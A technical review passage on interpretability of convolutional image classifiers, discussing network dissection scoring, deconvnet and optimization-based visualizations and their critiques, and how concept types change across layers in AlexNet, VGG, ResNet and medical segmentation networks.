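The unit is labelled a texture detector, although 70% of its activity is in the pictures with objects and it covers more window than chequered pattern. If all images counted for both concepts, the window would score 0.077 and the chequered pattern 0.061, so leaving out the other images raises the texture's score more than the object's. The conv4 unit that people labelled "windows" and dissection labelled "chequered" may be an example, but the papers don't give its scores for the two concepts.

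Texture scores leave out most of Broden's images. The 47 textures have an average of 140 images each, so at most 6,580 images count, or about a tenth of Broden. A unit could have nine tenths of its active region in the other images and still get a high texture score. This may be one reason raters rejected 14 of the 23 texture labels in conv5. By the same calculation, scene scores count at most 17,784 images, or 28% of Broden. Colour scores, by contrast, count nearly all of a unit's activity.

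Texture and scene labels also cover the whole picture, so any activity inside a chequered picture counts as overlap, even if it falls on a plain area. If a unit responds to every chequered picture and no other texture, its IoU equals the share of those pictures' area that it covers, so it must cover 4% to qualify. An average texture covers roughly 2% of the texture pictures. With $q$ at 0.005, the highest possible IoU for such a texture is about 0.23. If all of the unit's active region lay in the texture pictures, $q$ would be about 0.05 and the highest possible IoU 0.44. Both values are far above the 0.055 for an average colour, so a unit that responds equally well to a colour and a texture is more likely to count as a texture unit. This works against colour in the early layers, so it cannot have produced colour's lead in conv1, but it may have contributed to texture's share in conv1 and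 conv2.

The released code also assigns each word that belongs to more than one type to the type in which it covers the most area. This makes it more likely that shared words explain why the six types add up to 1,376 classes while the papers give a total of 1,197. The rule could also reduce the number of part units. If a word names both an object and a part, and covers more area as an object, every unit with that label counts as an object unit.

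### Counting units and counting concepts

Bau and colleagues usually report the number of unique detectors, which counts each detected concept once, instead of the number of matching units. The two can differ widely. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where they developed the method, published results for conv3 of an AlexNet partway through training, in which 101 of 384 units passed the cut-off but covered only 38 concepts. Nine of these units were labelled "grass", seven "tree" and at least three "sky". In its results for conv5 at a later point in training, 102 of 256 units passed and covered 64 concepts. Conv5 had almost the same number of detectors as conv3 but 68% more unique detectors, though part of this difference may come from the additional training.

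The nineteen conv3 units labeled as grass, trees or sky also suggest that early "object" units often respond to surfaces, although they do not prove it. None of these units has an IoU above 0.09.

A layer also can't have more unique detectors of a type than Broden has concepts of that type, so the maximum is 11 for colours, 47 for textures and 584 for objects. The table below lists the numbers of interpretable units in the Places205 AlexNet, each followed by the highest number of different concepts those units could cover.

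| Concept type | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 36 / 11 | 45 / 11 | 44 / 11 | 19 / 11 | 12 / 11 |
| texture | 19 / 19 | 53 / 47 | 64 / 47 | 72 / 47 | 23 / 23 |
| object | 2 / 2 | 22 / 22 | 109 / 109 | 127 / 127 | 114 / 114 |

The actual numbers of concepts are lower, since several units usually share an object label as well, but the maximum alone is enough to change the profile. Colour leads texture in conv1 by almost two to one when units are counted, but texture could lead when unique concepts are counted. Colour's decline over the five layers, from 36 units to 12, could almost disappear, because 12 units can still cover all eleven colours. A plot of unique detectors therefore makes the early layers look poorer in concepts and the growth of objects look steeper than a plot of units does. Zhou and colleagues note that the measure might favour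 large networks, which have more units to cover rare concepts.

Both papers assign each unit only to the type of its best label, but the released script for the summary figures also counts a unit under every other type in which its best score exceeds 0.04. A unit with an IoU of 0.08 for "grass" and 0.05 for "green" would count once as an object detector and once as a colour detector. Plots of unique detectors may therefore include some units more than once. The code that draws the bar graph for a single layer follows the papers' rule. Double counting cannot have affected the table of interpretable units, because its rows add up to the number of interpretable units in each layer.

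### Stability across cut-offs

Bau and colleagues respond to doubts about the 0.04 cut-off by saying that the relative order is stable, by which they mean the order of the networks. For example, a ResNet has more unique detectors than an AlexNet at any reasonable cut-off. Most of these comparisons also use only the last convolutional layer.

The ceiling implies that the mix of concept types within a layer could change with the cut-off. With $q$ at 0.005, a cut-off of 0.04 excludes all colours that cover more than 12.5% of the pixels, 0.02 excludes those above 25%, and 0.01 excludes only those above 50%. Lowering the cut-off therefore admits common colours that the ceiling had ruled out, but it does not exclude most objects at any of these cut-offs. The mix also depends on the activation threshold, as Zhou and colleagues' results for conv5 show.

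The released code saves each unit's best score for every concept type, so anyone with those scores can test the scoring rule's effect directly by recounting the types in each layer at different cut-offs, without running the network again. A different activation threshold requires a new run, which takes about 40 minutes for conv5 with the default settings. Neither paper includes such a comparison for all five layers.

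## Comparison with deconvolution visualizations

Four years before dissection, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, described the layers of a network much like AlexNet. They made pictures of what had activated each unit and interpreted them by eye, without a list of concepts or a scoring rule. They found broadly the same order from early to late layers as dissection did. This supports dissection's findings, provided that the pictures show what the units respond to.

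### How a deconvnet works

A deconvnet runs a trained network backwards, from one activation down to the pixels. It has no weights of its own and reuses the network's filters. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run a photograph through the network. In every pooling window, record which position had the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
2. Choose one activation, at one position in one unit's map, and set all other activations in that layer to zero.
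3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch records, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero, since activations in the original network are never negative.
5. Filter: apply the transposed filters, which means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally. In effect, each value adds a copy of its unit's filter, multiplied by the value, to the maps of the layer below.
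6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the result is an image. Layers without pooling skip step 3.

Suppose a 2×2 pooling window contains the values 1, 5, 0 and 2. The network passes on the 5, and the switch records its position at the top right. If a value of 3 reaches this window on the way back, the deconvnet puts it at the top right and zeros in the other three positions. The original 1, 0 and 2 are lost, so unpooling only approximately reverses pooling.

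For a first-layer unit, the result is the unit's filter, and the photograph determines only its position and brightness. From the second layer on, the photograph matters more, because an activation in layer 2 spreads over the 96 maps of layer 1, and the switches determine where each of those filters appears in the picture. Each further pooling layer adds another set of switches.

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million ImageNet images. For each unit in a random subset from layers 2 to 5, they found the nine strongest activations across the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They projected each activation down to pixels separately and printed the results beside the matching patches of the photographs. Showing nine pictures instead of one gives some idea of how much the pattern can vary while still activating the unit.

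### The two descriptions side by side

The table compares their reading with the three most common concept types in each layer of the Places205 AlexNet, as counted by Zhou and colleagues. The percentages are shares of interpretable units.

| Layer | Zeiler and Fergus, by eye | Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | filters shown directly | colour 63%, texture 33%, object 4% |
| 2 | corners, edges combined with colours | texture 42%, colour 36%, object 17% |
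| 3 | similar textures, such as mesh patterns and text | object 44%, texture 26%, colour 18% |
| 4 | more class-specific patterns, such as dog faces and birds' legs | object 49%, texture 28%, colour and part 7% each |
| 5 | whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs | object 59%, texture 12%, scene 11% |

Both descriptions progress from simple patterns to objects, although they come from different networks and methods. They differ most on when objects appear. Zeiler and Fergus first mention whole objects at layer 5, whereas dissection already finds some object units in conv2, and objects are its largest group from conv3 on. Zeiler and Fergus associate textures with layer 3, while in the dissection results texture units have their largest share in conv2 and are most numerous in conv4. Corners and edges, which characterize layer 2 for Zeiler and Fergus, are missing from the dissection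 results because Broden has no labels for them.

Zeiler and Fergus also made a measurement that supports this order and doesn't depend on interpreting pictures. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer and tested it on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. With 60 training images per category, accuracy rose from 24.6% for layer 1 to 39.6%, 46.0%, 51.3% and 65.6% for layers 2 through 5. Later layers therefore make it easier to tell objects apart. However, this result applies to each layer as a whole, and a layer could do well without having a single unit that detects one object.

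### Why the two descriptions differ

Part of the difference may come from the networks. When Zeiler and Fergus applied their method to the original AlexNet, they found that its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The first layer's stride of 4 also caused artefacts in layer 2. They therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and used a stride of 2 in the first two layers. If the other filters and the pooling windows have the same widths as in AlexNet, the receptive field formula gives 27 pixels for layer 2 and 75 for layer 3, compared with 51 and 99 in AlexNet. A layer 2 unit in the new network would then cover just over a quarter of the area its AlexNet counterpart covers, so it would be less likely to respond to anything as large as an object.

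The two networks were also trained on different images, the dissected AlexNet on scenes and Zeiler and Fergus's network on ImageNet's objects, many of which are animals. The dog faces and birds' legs at layer 4 fit the 2014 study, in which the ImageNet version of AlexNet had more units that detected object parts than the Places version.

Zeiler and Fergus also looked at only a sample of units, while dissection covers all of them. Sampling could explain why they reported no objects at layer 2, but hardly at layer 3. In the Places205 AlexNet, 22 of the 256 units in conv2 are object units, so a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 23% of the time. In conv3, 109 of 384 are object units, and a sample of the same size would miss them all less than 1% of the time. But Zeiler and Fergus described the layer in one line, so they may have seen a few object units in layer 3 and left them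 out because textures were more typical.

The two descriptions of layer 3 most likely differ because of their vocabulary. Early object units often seem to respond to surfaces such as grass, which Broden counts as objects. A person who sees nine patches of grass with no outline or shape in common could reasonably call the same unit a texture unit.

Objects appear later in the deconvnet figures than in dissection, and the strength of the activations can't explain the difference. The deconvnet figures use only a unit's nine strongest activations, a far stricter selection than dissection's top 0.5%. Since looser thresholds lead to more generic labels, the stricter selection should make units look more specific, and objects should appear earlier in the deconvnet figures.

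### The unit that responds to grass

One unit in layer 5 shows how much a unit's label can depend on the visualization used. The photo patches that activate it most seem to have little in common, because their foreground objects are all different. The deconvnet visualizations leave out these objects and show the grass behind them, so Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the unit responds to grass.

Someone who saw only the patches might name one of the foreground objects or find no common theme. With the deconvnet pictures, the same person would probably say the unit detects grass. A grass unit doesn't fit the general description of layer 5 as a layer of whole objects.

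The patches for this unit are ambiguous. The deconvnet pictures point to one interpretation, but whether it is correct depends on how much of each picture comes from the unit and how much from the photograph.

### How much comes from the photograph

In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the switches come from a particular photograph, so a deconvnet picture does not directly show what a unit has learned. They had trained an ImageNet network without pooling layers, which allowed them to run the deconvnet without switches and therefore without a photograph. This worked for the first three layers. The usual Gabor filters appeared only in the third layer, so even what the first layer detects depends on the architecture. In the higher layers, the deconvnet produced no sharp or recognizable structure. Springenberg and colleagues' explanation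 is that higher units respond to many different versions of a thing, and no single image can represent them all.

To get clearer pictures, they developed guided backpropagation, which changes how the signal passes back through the step that sets negative values to zero. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had already connected the deconvnet with the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change an output. The two methods differ mainly in how they handle the zeroing step. The gradient lets a signal through only if the value in the forward pass was positive, and the deconvnet only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both. The table shows what each method passes on in four example cases.

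| Value in the forward pass | Signal coming back | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To compare the methods with switches, Springenberg and colleagues added pooling layers to their trained network. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. They note that the deconvnet may have been at a disadvantage because the network was trained without pooling. In a version of AlexNet trained with pooling, guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures. However, guided backpropagation also depends on the photograph, because the photograph produces the forward values in the table's first column.

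A more direct test is to keep the photograph and change the unit. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and saved the switches. They then ran the deconvnet three times with those switches, starting from the most active unit, then from another unit chosen at random, and then from a random mixture of all units. The three pictures barely differed, especially in the deeper layers, although they should have looked clearly different if they described the units. The gradient and a hybrid method equivalent to guided backpropagation had the same problem. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that such pictures are poor direct descriptions of units, particularly deep ones.

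They also doubt that the deconvnet picks out the important part of a photograph. They tested this on 4,276 ImageNet photographs, using each method to produce a picture from the most active class output. They then turned that picture into an outline of the main object and compared it with one drawn by a person. With AlexNet, the deconvnet reached an average IoU of 48.3%, only slightly above the 46.3% reached by a fixed blurred spot that was the same for every photograph. The gradient reached 57.1%.

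These results come from standard versions of AlexNet and VGG, a deeper network from 2014. Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's modified network, and their deconvnet pictures looked less sharp than the published ones. The modified network might have done somewhat better.

### Why a deconvnet can copy the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain how a photograph can reappear even if the network has learned nothing. Their analysis begins with a small network with random weights. Take a patch $y$ of the photograph and a filter $w$ whose weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. If only the filters that respond positively to the patch contribute to the picture, and all others count as zero, the average contribution is

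$$\mathbb{E}\left[w \cdot \mathbf{1}(w^{\top}y > 0)\right] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The right-hand side is a scaled copy of the patch. Each filter that responds to a patch resembles it slightly and is otherwise random. Adding many of these filters cancels the random parts and leaves the patch.

Guided backpropagation is designed to select the filters that responded to the photograph. It blocks the signal wherever the forward value was negative. The deconvnet has no such rule, and in a random network without pooling it produces noise. With max-pooling, the switches send the signal back to the position of the largest value in each pooling window, which is usually positive because activations are never negative. The deconvnet then also uses mostly filters that responded to the photograph, so it reconstructs the photograph too. The match between switches and positive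 responses is imperfect, which may explain the texture-like artefacts in its pictures.

Nie and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. When they added max-pooling to their small random network, the deconvnet picture changed from noise to a recognizable cat. In a random 16-layer VGG network (VGG-16), the picture reproduced the fine details of the photograph. Random filters hold no information about cats, so those details can only have come from the photograph.

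In a trained VGG-16, the learned filters remove many patches, such as those without edges, so the picture is only a partial copy of the photograph, but it is nearly the same for every output. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random and compared the pictures. The two deconvnet pictures were much more alike than the two gradient pictures. The researchers also changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The deconvnet picture stayed almost the same, while the gradient picture changed considerably.

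All these experiments start from the class outputs, whereas Zeiler and Fergus started from convolutional units. Part of the explanation is that units in the first fully connected layer have very similar sets of weights and therefore send back nearly the same signal. That part doesn't apply to convolutional units, which lie below that layer. The test by Mahendran and Vedaldi is more relevant to Zeiler and Fergus's visualizations because it included the pooling layer directly after conv5, where the pictures also changed little from unit to unit.

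### The occlusion test

Zeiler and Fergus tested their own deconvnet visualizations by covering parts of a photograph. They moved a grey square across it and recorded, at each position, the total activation of the layer 5 unit that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. If the visualization correctly shows what the unit responds to, the activation should fall when the square covers it.

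"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" gives three examples in which covering the part of a photograph shown in a unit's deconvnet picture lowered the unit's activation. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, that part was the dog's face. Covering it also lowered the network's confidence in "pomeranian", and if the ball in the photograph remained visible, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". What a unit responds to can differ from what decides the network's answer, as the other two examples show. In the second photograph, the unit responded to the text on a car, although the classification depended most on a wheel. In the third, the unit responded to human faces, while the classification depended on a dog.

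Zeiler and Fergus take the test as validation of their deconvnet pictures. It is good evidence about where these three units respond, because it changes the photograph and measures the effect without using the deconvnet. It is weaker evidence for the deconvnet itself. A layer 5 unit in their network has a receptive field about 139 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, and both the deconvnet picture and any fall in activation have to come from within that area. They would therefore partly agree even if the deconvnet merely copied part of the photograph. A stronger test would use two units that respond to different things at the same place, and check whether their pictures differ accordingly.

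The objections matter less for the early layers. At layer 1 the visualization is the filter itself, and Springenberg and colleagues could visualize the first three layers of their network without using a photograph. It is therefore fairly safe to interpret layer 2 as responding to corners and edges. Interpreting layer 5 relies more on the photographs, but they are also evidence because the unit's activations determined which nine appear. Even if one in a hundred validation images contained a keyboard, getting nine keyboards in nine patches by chance would be practically impossible, so the patches alone are enough to link the unit with keyboards.

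It is less certain that the grass unit detects grass. Its patches have little in common apart from the background, so the claim relies on the deconvnet having left out the foreground because the unit does not respond to it. Grass in all nine backgrounds would still be some evidence, but Zeiler and Fergus do not report an occlusion test for this unit.

### Images made by optimization

*Feature Visualization* (Olah and others, 2017) describes another way to avoid the influence of a photograph, which is to start from random noise. The method calculates how each pixel affects a unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly to increase the activation, and repeats. Mahendran and Vedaldi agree that their objection doesn't apply to such methods, since there is no carefully chosen photograph at the start and the pattern of active units changes along with the image.

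Olah's team applied the method to InceptionV1 and gave a heading to each group of layers. The lecture slides of Koop (2021) reproduce these headings:

- edges in conv2d0
- textures in mixed3a
- patterns in mixed4a
- parts in mixed4b and mixed4c
- objects in mixed4d and mixed4e

The concepts again appear in the same order as in dissection, but here two layers have parts as their heading. This is closer to the usual account, which *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (Hadji and Wildes, 2018) summarizes as a progression from edges to parts to whole objects. In the dissection counts for AlexNet, parts are rare in every layer. The headings summarize selected images, so they do not show how many units in mixed4b detect parts.

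Optimized images can help separate what activates a unit from what tends to appear nearby. If a unit responds to grass, for example, its optimized image need not contain a dog or a horse, which often appear in photographs of grass. Without constraints, however, the method produces noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the unit strongly but do not occur in real photographs. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalizing fine detail or requiring the image to keep activating the unit after small shifts and rotations. Some use a second model that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic images, but makes it harder to tell which details come from the unit and which from the second model.

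A single optimized image can also suggest the wrong type of concept. In *Feature Visualization*, the optimized image for one unit in mixed4a has two eyes and downward curves and looks like the top of a dog's head. When Olah's team produced several images that had to differ from each other, some had no eyes, but all showed fur. The photographs that activate the unit confirmed that it mostly detects texture rather than a body part, and they included a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. Another unit, in mixed4e, responds to cats, foxes and cars, so no single object label describes it, although its layer is grouped under the heading "objects".

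### Whether optimized images work like photographs

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether InceptionV1 processes an optimized image the same way as a photograph of the same thing. They used the units of the last layer because each one stands for a known class. With the class "cat", for example, they compared the activations that the optimized cat image produced in each layer with those that cat photographs produced. The similarity score is 1 if the optimized image is as similar to cat photographs as they are to each other, and 0 if it is no more similar to them than photographs of unrelated classes are.

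The values were close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The optimized cat image therefore produced the right output, but in most layers it activated units that were no more related to cats than to pizzas or aeroplanes. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat also has different edges and colours from a photograph. But the low values continued into layers that Olah's team had described as responding to parts and complex concepts, where a good image of a cat should activate the same units as real cats.

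Geirhos and colleagues also altered networks so that their optimized images showed arbitrary pictures, while their behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same. This requires access to the network and provides little evidence about ordinary networks, but it proves that an optimized image need not reflect how a network responds to photographs.

They support this with a mathematical result. An optimized image at best shows where a unit's activation is highest, and different functions can have the same maximum at the same point. Even someone who knows exactly which images give the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, cannot in general predict whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest. This holds for neural networks as a class, so a guarantee would require additional knowledge about the network. The result does not mean that optimized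 images are usually wrong, since the proof only requires that they fail for some possible network.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to form hypotheses and checking these with other methods, including photographs. The fur unit was checked this way. Dissection is less exposed to this problem because it measures responses to real photographs across all of Broden, although it considers only the strongest responses. It is still unclear how much the problem affects the headings for the middle layers of InceptionV1. Geirhos and colleagues tested only images for the last layer, where the correct label is known, and no label for a unit in mixed4b is equally certain.

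## The progression in deeper convolutional classifiers

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, so one measurement per layer takes only five measurements. Later classifiers are much deeper. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and ResNet-152 has about 150. In such networks, the change from simple patterns to objects could happen evenly across the layers or mostly in a few of them.

### Four networks trained on the same scenes

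In the journal version of the dissection paper, published online in 2018, Zhou and colleagues compared AlexNet with VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. All four networks had learned to classify scenes from Places365, so the choice of training images cannot explain differences between them. For all five layers of AlexNet and a selection of layers from the other three, they plotted the number of unique detectors, both as a count and as a share of the layer's units. In every network, the higher layers had more object and scene detectors.

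Counting unique detectors favours wide layers, and the later layers of these networks are usually wider. In a 50-layer ResNet, for example, the last three blocks end in layers of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units. Dividing the count by the number of units corrects for this but puts very wide layers at a disadvantage, because Broden has only 1,197 concepts. A layer with 2,048 units can never reach a share above about 58%, while the last layer of VGG-16, with 512 units, could in principle reach 100%. This may partly explain why the ranking of the networks depends on the measure. ResNet has the most unique detectors in its last layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but VGG has the highest share.

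The text of the paper does not name the layers selected from the three deeper networks. For ResNet-152, even ten layers would be less than a tenth of the total. A few layers are enough to show that objects are more common in late layers than in early ones, but not where objects overtake textures or whether the change is gradual. Sampling a few layers can also miss a concept type's peak if it falls between them. In AlexNet, for example, conv1 and conv5 have similar numbers of texture units, so sampling only those two would miss the peak in conv4.

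The layer with the most object detectors also does not necessarily contain the best detector for each object. Zhou and colleagues show the units in each network that best match certain objects. Some of GoogLeNet's are in module 4e, two modules before the last. One of these units responds to both horses and dogs, and another to jets and other white ellipsoids.

### All thirteen layers of VGG-16

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) dissected every convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. The table compares conv5_1 and conv5_3, the first and last layers in the fifth of the network's five groups of convolutional layers. It shows how many different concepts of each type their units match, with the type's share of the layer's total in brackets. The second column gives the number of concepts of each type that the method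 could have found.

| Concept type | Available concepts | conv5_1 | conv5_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| object | 335 | 28 (40%) | 51 (55%) |
| part | 1,452 | 25 (36%) | 22 (24%) |
| material | 25 | 9 (13%) | 12 (13%) |
| colour | 11 | 8 (11%) | 8 (9%) |
| Total | 1,823 | 70 | 93 |

(The paper gives the total number of concepts as 1,825, two more than its own figures for the four types add up to.)

The number of object classes matched by units is highest in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, at 51, and the number of parts is highest in conv5_1, at 25. Bau and colleagues chart the other layers without stating their counts. According to the chart's caption, most object detectors emerge in the last convolutional layers.

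Between conv5_1 and conv5_3, the number of object classes rises by 82% while the other types barely change. The two layers are fairly comparable because they have the same number of units, the same 14×14 activation maps and the same scoring rule, so the increase in objects does not come from wider layers or coarser maps. The peak in parts is much less certain because it rests on a difference of three concepts in one trained network.

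These counts cannot be compared directly with AlexNet's because the method changed in several ways. In the 2020 study, a segmentation network, rather than people, outlined the concepts. This allowed Bau and colleagues to use held-out photographs from Places365, which resemble the classifier's training images more closely than Broden does. But the segmentation network's outlines are imperfect, with an average IoU of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit that matched an object's true outline perfectly could therefore get a low score.

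The list of parts changed even more. To find units that specialize in parts, Bau and colleagues added four part classes for each object class, covering its top, bottom, left and right halves. The 335 object classes produce 1,340 of these halves, compared with only 112 ordinary parts. A unit that responds to the tops of trees could count as a part unit here, whereas in Broden its best label would probably be "tree". Parts make up about 80% of the new vocabulary but less than a fifth of Broden's, so the change in vocabulary may explain some of VGG-16's many part units.

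The activation threshold was also loosened, from the strongest 0.5% of activations to the strongest 1%. Colours that cover more of the pictures can now reach the IoU cut-off, which may help explain why both layers still match eight of the eleven colours. The new vocabulary has no textures or scenes, so the study cannot show whether texture detectors become rarer towards the end of VGG-16.

### Labelling with CLIP in ResNet and VGG

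A more recent test replaces outlines altogether. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, labelled units in ImageNet classifiers with a small version of CLIP. Their method, SemanticLens, works as follows:

1. Collect the images that activate a unit most strongly and crop each one to the region that matters for the unit.
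2. Convert the cropped images into vectors with CLIP and average them.
3. Convert each label in a fixed list into a vector in the same way, and choose the label whose vector is most similar to the average.
4. Leave the unit unlabelled if this similarity is less than 0.025 above that of an empty label.

Dreyer and colleagues then sorted the labels into nine categories, including colours, textures, animals, objects and two kinds of parts. They did this for the units at the end of each of the four blocks of ResNet50v2, their name for a 50-layer ResNet trained longer and better than the standard ResNet50. Colours and textures were relatively more common in the lower blocks, and animals and objects in the higher ones. In the last block, the most common labels were "dog" (146 of the 2,048 units), "insect" (34), "food" (32) and "bird" (31). Dog units make up 7% of that layer, close to the 6% in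 the last layer of the ImageNet AlexNet whose units people labelled in 2014.

The comparison of last layers suggests that both depth and training matter. VGG-16 had relatively more high-level concepts than VGG-13, which has three fewer layers. ResNet50v2 had more animals and fewer animal parts than ResNet50, which has the same depth. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to ResNet50v2's longer training, which leads to units that are more specific to one class. For example, ResNet50 uses one mop-like unit to recognize both mops and Komondors, dogs with white, corded coats, while ResNet50v2 has learned a separate unit for the dog. Differences between architectures, including those among the four networks of 2018, may therefore partly reflect how long or how well each network was trained.

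The reliability of the lower half of this profile depends on the labels. Dreyer and colleagues tested the labels by generating 40 artificial images for each one and measuring how strongly the images activated the unit. A label scores 1 if its images activate the unit more than those of any other label, and 0 if they activate it least. The table shows the average scores for the first 200 units in each block of ResNet50v2, using labels from Broden.

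| Label | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chosen at random | 0.505 | 0.509 | 0.389 | 0.086 |
| chosen by SemanticLens | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.457 | 0.448 |
| Difference | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.068 | 0.362 |

In the first two blocks, the chosen labels are hardly better than random ones. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the available labels do not suit these layers. This fits the earlier finding that raters accepted only 37% of dissection's labels in AlexNet's conv1. The test and the layer profile used different lists of labels, but the same problem probably affects both. The shares of colours and textures in the lower blocks are therefore much less reliable than the shares of animals and objects in the last block.

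The scores of random labels also support a change from general to specific units, and they don't depend on the names that SemanticLens gives the units. A random label scores about 0.5 if a unit's responses to the different concepts are spread fairly evenly between its weakest and its strongest. In the last block, the score falls to 0.086, which means that a typical unit responds strongly to a few of Broden's concepts and weakly to nearly all the others.

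The list of labels has no category for lines or edges, but it includes "edge" and "corner" among the object parts. An early unit correctly labeled "edge" would therefore count as a detector of object parts. The list also classes "fur" as an animal part and "fur texture" as a texture, so a small difference in similarity can decide the type of a fur unit.

### Photographs of crops and weeds

Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, looked for simple visual properties in networks trained on five collections of agricultural and flower photographs. They examined three layers, which they call mid, mid-deep and deep, in each of four architectures (VGG16, InceptionV3, DenseNet121 and ResNet50V2). They used numerical measures of an image, such as the strength and direction of its edges or the coarseness of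 its texture, instead of concept names.

For each unit and image property, a program searched for a range of values typical of images that activated the unit strongly but not of images that activated it weakly. Dalal and colleagues then tested the range on new images and accepted it if the unit was significantly more active on images within it and the difference was at least medium in size. On average, 40.2% of the tested unit-property pairs passed in the mid layers, 26.9% in the mid-deep layers and 12.0% in the deep layers. Edge measures had the highest overall pass rate, at 64.5%.

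The decline fits the usual order, since simple properties should describe fewer units as the units come to respond to whole objects. But two aspects of the study's design could also explain it. The images were 20×20 pixel patches from the corners and centre of each photograph, and most contained little or none of the plant the network had to recognize, so a late unit that detects a particular leaf disease would have had almost nothing to respond to. The researchers also used a language model to select which properties to test at each depth, based on the kind of features it predicted there. If it selected edge measures more often for the mid layers, the rate there would be higher for that reason alone.

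Dalal and colleagues also did not test any early layers, and even their mid layer in VGG16 is the seventh of 13. They left out colour measures because the language model classified these as suitable only for early layers, so their results provide no evidence about the decline of colour. The pass rates also vary considerably between sets of images. In the centre patches of a collection of crops and weeds, 29.1% of the pairs still passed in the deep layers, more than the 24.5% for the least successful set in the mid layers.

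### Medical images

Several studies have dissected networks trained on medical images, but not all of them compare layers. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) adapted four ImageNet classifiers to detect breast cancer and asked two radiologists and a medical physicist to describe what the units responded to. The experts recognized masses, calcifications and calcified vessels, although the training labels indicated only whether cancer was present. Wu and colleagues examined only the last convolutional layer of each network, or the last two in ResNet-152, because they expected earlier layers to contain mostly low-level features. Their results confirm that late units can match medical concepts, but they did not test whether earlier units detect simpler features.

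Broden's concept types also fit mammograms poorly. One late unit responded to "fatty breast texture". A texture would be a simple concept in a photograph of a room, but radiologists look for this one in mammograms, so a texture in a late layer is not necessarily an exception to the progression in this field.

The studies of brain tumours compare layers, but their networks outline the tumour rather than classify the image. Most have the U-Net design, in which the first half of the network shrinks the activation maps, the second half enlarges them, and skip connections pass information directly from the first half to the second. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) describes a study by Kori and colleagues in which such a network detected edges in its lower layers and the tumour in its upper ones.

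Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, describe a different sequence. They dissected three networks and found units for the whole tumour, for the swelling around it, and for grey and white matter, which had no training label. They then used Grad-CAM to see which region mattered most in each layer. Grad-CAM weights each unit's activation map by the unit's influence on the output and adds the maps together. The background mattered most at first, then the brain and the tumour as a whole, and only in the last layers the separate regions within the tumour. In the two networks with skip or residual connections, the tumour stood out within the first few layers.

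Grad-CAM shows where a layer is active but not what its units detect, so the network may not be doing the opposite of building a whole from its parts, even though it looks that way. A tumour is often brighter than the surrounding tissue in some types of brain scan, so early units that respond only to brightness could highlight it without representing a tumour. Natekar and colleagues don't count units of each type by layer, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the order that dissection finds in classifiers.

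The U-Net design can bring simple features back in the late layers. *Segmentation Ability Map* (2022), a study of medical segmentation networks, found texture and boundaries in the early layers of a U-Net and the object's approximate location in the middle layers, where the feature maps are smallest. The late layers recovered the detailed boundaries. This exception to a steady progression is to be expected, because a U-Net has to draw an exact outline, while a classifier only has to name what is in the picture and can discard such detail. Transformers for segmentation may behave more like classifiers in this respect. In *Med-SegLens* (2026), features in a brain tumour network became more closely aligned with the tumour from the early to the late layers, though the comparison covers only the half of the network that processes the scan.

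### Where the networks differ

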